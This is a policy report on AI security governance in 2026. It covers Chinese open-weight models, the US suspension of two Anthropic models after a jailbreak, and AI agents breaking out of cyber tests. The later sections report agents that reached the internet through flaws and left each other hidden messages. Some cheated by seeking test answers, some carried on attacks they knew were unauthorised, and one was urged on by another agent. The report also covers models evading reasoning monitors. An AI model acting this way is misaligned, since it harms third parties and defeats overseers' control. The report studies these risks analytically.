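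CAISI's measurements seem more trustworthy than the statements politicians attach to them, partly because anyone can download the models and repeat many of the tests. The 94% figure does not establish Lutnick's conclusion that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", because that conclusion depends on what Beijing might do, which CAISI did not test.

### The House chairs' report

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a study of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China spent seven months on the study, collecting documents from three companies and receiving classified briefings. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the report presents the companies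 as "illustrative, not exhaustive" and that the parts Bot Mutiny reviewed don't accuse them of breaking the law.

Most of the evidence here on American companies' use of Chinese models comes from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

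The chairs compare this with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that models are worse because users can adapt, rename and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. The Cursor case supports their claim that models are hard to trace. The evidence that models are hard to replace is weaker. DoorDash estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, which phone companies could not do with their network equipment.

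Other evidence concerns the Chinese military and criminals. A July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek. This suggests that the army finds the model useful, but not that anyone has sabotaged the copies used in America. The committees also cite breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These breaches are a good example of misuse, which stopping DoorDash from using Chinese models would not have prevented.

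The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them:

- build an American open-weight alternative
- set a standard for establishing where a model comes from
- create an "AI bill of materials", an ingredients list showing which models a product contains
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
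- evaluate Chinese models systematically

The ban is easiest to justify for critical infrastructure, because nobody can prove that a model has no planted behaviour and a mistake could shut down a power grid. It would be hard to justify for uses such as restaurant recommendations. An American alternative would have to be cheap, because Straight Arrow reports that Chinese models can cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, compared with roughly $4 for comparable American ones.

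### What can a government do after the download?

A downloaded model works without its developer. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. If Moonshot deleted them, every existing copy would still run, and people could keep copying and altering them. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face in March 2026. A recall would require finding every copy, including renamed ones and those on private machines, and persuading every owner, including criminals, to delete theirs. The House committees say that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

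This permanence has the advantage that a test of a downloaded model stays valid for that copy, because the developer can't secretly change the file. Permanence also limits dependence on China, because Beijing can't switch off a model that an American company already has. Beijing could still withhold newer versions, and Lawfare reports that it has been weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI.

Governments can still control some of what lawful users do. Straight Arrow describes three proposals in Washington: adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts Americans' dealings with listed organisations; publishing a warning; and making companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared damage to innovation blocked them, but Kimi K3 then revived the debate. Listing a company may achieve little by itself, since Z.ai was already on the list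 by the time of the House report and its models continued to spread. Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

None of these measures would take a model away from a hostile state or a criminal gang. To defend against such groups, a government can mainly test new models as soon as they appear and get security flaws fixed in the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up in hacking.

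## What happened when the United States acted on a security finding?

In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. An American developer can switch off a closed model within hours, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in public use. The department withdrew the order 18 days later without having published its evidence.

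### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company, quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters article published by Dawn, said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

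Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that his company's researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 12 officials spoke several times with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

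Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

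The shutdown also affected people using the models for defence. The NSA lost access to Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. UK AISI lost models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). European politicians saw a different danger. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it.

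On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations and their foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had the stronger safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, since they could check 100 organisations but not the general public.

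Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, reports that, as conditions of the return, Anthropic would tell officials about malicious use, plan later releases with them and search for weaknesses in its own security. Anthropic also promised officials computing power for their research and early access to its most capable models.

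### What had the researchers shown?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account the day after the order. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found the flaw, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which also reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, anyone who learned the technique could have had one of the world's best hacking tools.

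Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On the day of the order, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. After two more weeks of work, the company added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

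Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tried on the exploit, at least eight, could reproduce it. Anthropic had a large financial stake in the result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test.

Outside experts mostly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who has advised on international export controls for software, read a copy of the researchers' report that Anthropic gave her and considered the results ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Many of them use such models at work, so they have relevant knowledge but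 also a reason to want Fable 5 back.

The comparison shows that the researchers' results were not special, but it doesn't show how much more a determined attacker could have obtained with the same method. Amazon also had little obvious reason to exaggerate, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials could reasonably fear that the flaw was more serious than the results showed, but they could have asked government testers to find out.

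An administration official said that other models on the market posed less risk because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached. But GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and Mythos 5 was only modestly better. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that UK AISI needed only six hours to find a "universal" jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works for many kinds of forbidden request. Even if OpenAI fixed that flaw quickly, the difference between the two companies' models looks small for such different treatment.

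The dispute over whether Amodei refused to help may depend partly on what officials asked for. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He could have been willing to repair the model but unwilling to withdraw it first, which would still have sounded like a refusal to an official who thought the flaw was dangerous.

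### Suspected Chinese access

In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported another possible reason for the order. An unnamed person told him officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said officials never raised the subject in their talks about the order.

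Press reports also differ on what the group supposedly did. Nolan summarises the claim as a suspicion that the group had used the flaw Amazon found in Fable 5, whereas Albergotti writes of access to Mythos itself. The difference matters because a better filter on Fable 5 would not stop a leak from the restricted programme. Lutnick's letter, as Reuters reported it, mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, which is a much weaker claim than saying that one of them already had. Without more evidence, the suspicion is a poor basis for judging the order.

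### What did the government's own testers find?

Both sides have cited CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to support their positions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such work was CAISI's responsibility within the department, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not say what CAISI had found.

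Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published this finding. The White House had told the centre that same month to stop publishing evaluations.

Kessler and Anthropic could both be right, because strong safeguards may still leave too much risk if the model is dangerous enough. But if CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, it's hard to see why one way around them justified a worldwide ban. It would help to know when CAISI reached its view. If it did so only after June 12, officials didn't have that view when they acted.

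The improved safeguards include a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary customers too.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

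The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology with military uses. Usually the department publishes rules that apply to every company. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Kessler said the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Skipping this step makes letters faster to issue but removes a chance for another department to notice a mistake.

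Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, so programmers from other countries, such as Canada, also lost access.

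The department also needed to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Sending a controlled item abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law calls the second kind a "deemed export" and treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. A model's weights fit these definitions fairly well, because if Anthropic sent them to a laboratory in Paris, the laboratory would have the technology itself.

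Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives that file. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the user sends a prompt and gets back an answer, without seeing the weights or source code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says export law is a poor match for online models because it deals with the transfer of a particular item from one party to another, while anyone can use an online model at any time.

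Congress also seemed to think existing law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, doubts that such use is an export under current rules, but considers the government's legal framework at least plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. A model's answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might therefore be an export, even if access to the model is not.

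*Harvard Law Review* finds this argument hard to apply to the June order, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help to build. It also doubts a second argument the government might make, that access to a model releases its technology because a foreign developer can copy some of the model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation). The deemed export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can reverse-engineer the program from it. A laborious way of extracting technology therefore does not seem to be enough to make access count as a release.

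The order was probably easiest to justify for foreign employees who could handle the weights. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may have included some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada, who had lost access to Fable 5. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers, but dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on whether remote use is an export, so the department can make that claim again.

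### What would a sound assessment have needed?

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for assessing reported jailbreaks. Testers would reproduce each technique, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity, and share the results across the government. Comparing models is the most valuable step because it measures marginal risk. If a widely available model gives the same help without a bypass, removing Fable 5 does very little to hinder an attacker. Anthropic reported such a comparison on the day of the order, so a basic comparison evidently didn't need weeks.

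Testers also need a common scale, or officials will disagree about whether the same finding is an emergency or a minor bug. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria, most of which resemble measures that CNAS proposed separately.

| Anthropic's criterion | What raises the score | Closest CNAS measure | Public evidence on Fable 5 |
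|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts much more than existing tools do | How dangerous the unlocked content is | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Universality | Disputed: Anthropic says narrow, Fox Business reports full access |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill and few attempts | None | Some manual work needed, according to Moussouris |
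| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Several expert teams reportedly succeeded within days |

On this evidence, the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably score low for capability gain and higher for discoverability. Combining these scores takes some judgement. A jailbreak that anyone can find but that provides no special capability is much less urgent than a secret one that enables attacks on power grids. CNAS also asks whether a jailbreak works for only one reply or throughout a long task. Anthropic's outline has no separate criterion for this, which is a weakness because a serious network attack can take a model many hours.

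The companies' scale has other problems. Developers would be grading flaws in their own products and have a reason to be lenient. Capability gain also depends on what other models can already do, so the same jailbreak would score lower each year as rivals improved. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, but officials would want to act well before that. Even so, a rough scale that both sides accept is better than arguing by phone.

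Written findings and a chance to reply would have helped to settle the facts. The June 12 letter gave no details of the government's concern, so Anthropic had to guess which report had prompted it. Officials could have told the company what testers had obtained, how often the technique worked and which models they had compared, while keeping the technique itself secret. Ninety minutes is enough time to switch off a model but hardly enough to check a technical claim, so a deadline of a day or two would have been more realistic.

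The response should also be proportionate to the finding. CNAS lists several steps short of a shutdown, including fixing the jailbreak, strengthening safeguards more broadly and limiting access to users with verified identities. Verifying identities would have taken Anthropic time, but it could have started work on a filter while officials tested the extent of the flaw.

### OpenAI's limited release

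OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners on June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, describe the partners as approved by the government, but OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with officials.

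OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default but thought a short preview was the best route to a wider release. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The limited phase had lasted 12 days by then. The delay was short for OpenAI, but a small company with one product and little cash might find the same wait much harder.

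### Has voluntary review become licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the voluntary framework is coercive in practice. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, written by the lawyers who represented Legion, makes the same argument.

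Some officials' statements support this. One told Axios in June that any future model above the Mythos level would have to go through the government before release. In July Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A frontier developer therefore seems to need permission, and risks punishment if it goes ahead without it. These are the main features of a licence, but the usual protections, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, are missing.

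There is still little evidence for a general licensing system, mainly one order and one request. Most developers have not faced either. The administration's August framework might have made the process more regular, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the export order. Sacks denied any connection. Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's conduct. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one judge found unlawful retaliation, while Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in a separate case. Neither ruling shows why Lutnick acted in June, but the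 dispute is a fair reason to want his evidence in writing.

There were also serious reasons to act quickly. A flaw that unlocked a leading hacking model could do damage within days, long before normal rule-making could finish. Officials may have to act before they know how bad a flaw is, and a mistaken suspension is easier to reverse than an attack on a hospital. These arguments justify the first few days of the order much better than the next two weeks, when officials had time to test the claim and record the result.

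Critics of the order mostly accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous model. Days before the order arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models judged unacceptably risky in third-party assessments, with protections against political favouritism. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, wants Congress to pass a law on testing and approving frontier models. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

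The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over online use, but would not in itself make the department compare models or hear the developer's side. The department could do more under its existing powers. Mayer Brown suggests that officials could publish a control that applies to every developer once they know which technical features worry them. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

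To keep the department able to act quickly, Congress could let it suspend a model immediately but have the order lapse after ten days unless officials gave the developer written findings and considered its reply. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to justify the June order by June 22, the day before Legion went to court.

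## Is a model that escapes control a safety problem or a security threat?

The US government restricted Anthropic's models in June because of what people might do with them. But on July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, without being told to, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Loss of control of this kind begins as a safety failure, because a developer's system does something the developer didn't want, without any outside attacker. For the victim, though, it is the same as any other break-in. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until July 20. Between those dates, Hugging Face presumably had to defend itself without knowing whether the agent belonged to a criminal, a foreign government or a careless AI lab.

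### What OpenAI's models did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was measuring the model's hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, and had left off the safeguards that protect its public products. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but agents running on the model found previously unknown flaws in an internal service for installing software. They used these flaws to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, then guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

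Over several days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, played a smaller part.

None of this raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they reached their answers. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the graders would check their method too.

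OpenAI thinks impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The AI Security Institute describes a similar but smaller case, in which a set-up mistake made a cyber test impossible to pass. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

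Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

People at OpenAI also missed early signs. In late May a team saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after an alert about unusual activity.

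### The cases at Anthropic and the British institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. The models therefore reached the organisations' systems without escaping from anything. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

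Anthropic calls the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around a model. This is convincing for an unreleased research model that broke into its target but stopped once it worked out that the target was real. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 continued because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

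Britain's AI Security Institute had its own incident during a test that it started on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. It gave the agents internet access to imitate a human attacker. OpenAI reports that the institute found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

| Case | How agents reached the internet | Did they know the targets were off limits? |
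|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | Broke out of an isolated test | Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open connection, left by mistake | Recognised that the target was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Open connection, left by mistake | Considered it, then decided it was still in a simulation |
| Anthropic's research model | Open connection, left by mistake | Realised late and stopped |
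| Models tested by UK AISI | The testers gave them access | The instructions named some systems as off limits |

Under the Google DeepMind paper's classification of risks by intent, OpenAI's case looks like misalignment because agents knowingly went against what the company wanted. Mythos 5's case looks more like a mistake. The model published malicious software on a public site after reasoning that this would be wrong if the internet were real. Fifteen real systems ran the software, and the distinction between misalignment and a mistake would matter little to their owners.

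### How officials classified the incidents

American cyber agencies treated the escapes as a computer security problem. In October, CISA and the NSA led the publication of guidance on making test environments harder to escape from. The guidance is voluntary, and *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed on the subject. In May, NIST officials were still outlining the problem. By October, NIST had joined the two agencies in listing ten voluntary practices for handling "rogue AI agent" incidents, from preparation to reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

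This approach has a practical advantage, because a network's owner can respond to an intruding agent in much the same way whoever sent it. Chris Krebs, who ran CISA in Trump's first term, told Axios that security chiefs should know whether they can spot an AI in their network and whether they can shut it down quickly (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). By December CISA was asking for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, according to Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026).

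A government could be the next victim of such an accident, even with no adversary involved. Former officials warn in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that old computer systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could give AI agents a similar way in.

Members of Congress have asked for both security and safety measures. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned how rigorously OpenAI secures and monitors its tests. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wanted federal safety standards and independent tests of whether models can evade their restrictions, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

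Prosecutors would have a harder time because the main US anti-hacking law punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended this. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) finds that existing law may not make clear who is liable.

UK AISI treated its own incident as both a safety failure and a security failure. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, with help from the NCSC. The institute also counts the incident as evidence that developers have not solved alignment, so a more secure test environment would address only part of the problem.

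UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. This is a problem for governments that focus on testing models before release. OpenAI didn't plan to release its research model, so a pre-release review would probably never have covered it. The institute wants to develop better practices with companies and is not asking for mandatory rules.

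The European Commission used the strongest words. In September it was looking into a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took over a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying it was not the first time that "control over AI agents has been lost". OpenAI is more cautious and calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that loss of control is now possible. If loss of control means that people cannot readily stop the system, the attack is a borderline case. Hugging Face and OpenAI each stopped the agents on their own systems once they understood what was happening, but OpenAI took weeks to understand it.

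### Does the EU's AI Act cover research?

The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a summary of a Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

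An investigation might fail because the AI Act exempts research. Under Article 2(8) of the 2024 text, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. The incidents happened during tests, and two of the models involved were research models that were not for sale, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an agent that reached the internet by accident.

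The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument is strongest for models that were already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7, and weakest for OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage.

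If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, developers have the fewest duties when a model may be at its most dangerous, because its safeguards are off and its abilities are still unknown. But Anthropic found its three incidents by looking for them, and a rule that treated every failed experiment as a possible offence could discourage companies from testing for dangerous abilities or disclosing what went wrong.

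### Why good behaviour is harder to prove than ability

A single success in a cyber test shows that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that a model will not act against its developer requires evidence of how it tends to behave, across situations that testers may not have thought of.

Even a very large number of clean tests leaves room for trouble. If something never happens in a series of independent trials, a statistician can put a rough upper limit, with 95% confidence, on how often it happens:

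Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of trials

Even if Anthropic had found no break-ins in its 141,006 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would break into something about 21 times a day. The rate for ordinary customers is probably far lower, since few of them ask for hacking and the public models have safeguards, but the test runs alone couldn't prove that.

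The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but OpenAI's agents learned from one another's messages, so one agent's discovery made misbehaviour more likely in many other runs.

Propensity also depends heavily on the setting. When OpenAI later repeated its tests with the software and instructions that normally surround ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A reassuring result from one setting may therefore not apply in another, such as when a thief steals the model and runs it without those instructions.

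Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on the tests.

Developers therefore have to build an argument from a lot of indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misbehaviour should do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop most of what remains. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often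 than the company believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

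The review was also limited because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. If METR is right, the reassurance depends mostly on evidence about capability, so it may not hold for the next model.

### Monitoring is getting harder

Even if testers can't show in advance that a model will behave safely, the developer can monitor it while it runs. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can check that text for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on the tests that went wrong. It later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to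 tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

That remedy works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated environments, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. In the accompanying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

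These experiments measure what models can do when asked to evade a monitor, so they do not show that models do so of their own accord. They do suggest that a developer would be less likely to notice if a model did, which makes OpenAI's new rule a weaker safeguard for future models than it would have been in July.

### Treating an AI agent like an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested in October that companies treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, an authorised person should always be able to stop the model during a task.

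The comparison fits well in some ways. A bank limits what each employee can reach, keeps records and asks a second person to approve large payments. Those controls work whether the employee is dishonest, confused or tricked. Officials could likewise take precautions with an AI agent without first settling whether it is misaligned or mistaken.

It also covers cases where one agent leads another astray. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems, but ran it after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. Security managers face a similar problem when an employee takes orders from someone with no authority to give them.

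But companies also rely on employees' fear of dismissal and prison, and on the records most employees have from earlier jobs. Neither has an equivalent for a model. A developer may replace its model every few months, so last year's good record would belong to a different system. One company can also run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and those copies may share a weakness that thousands of employees would not.

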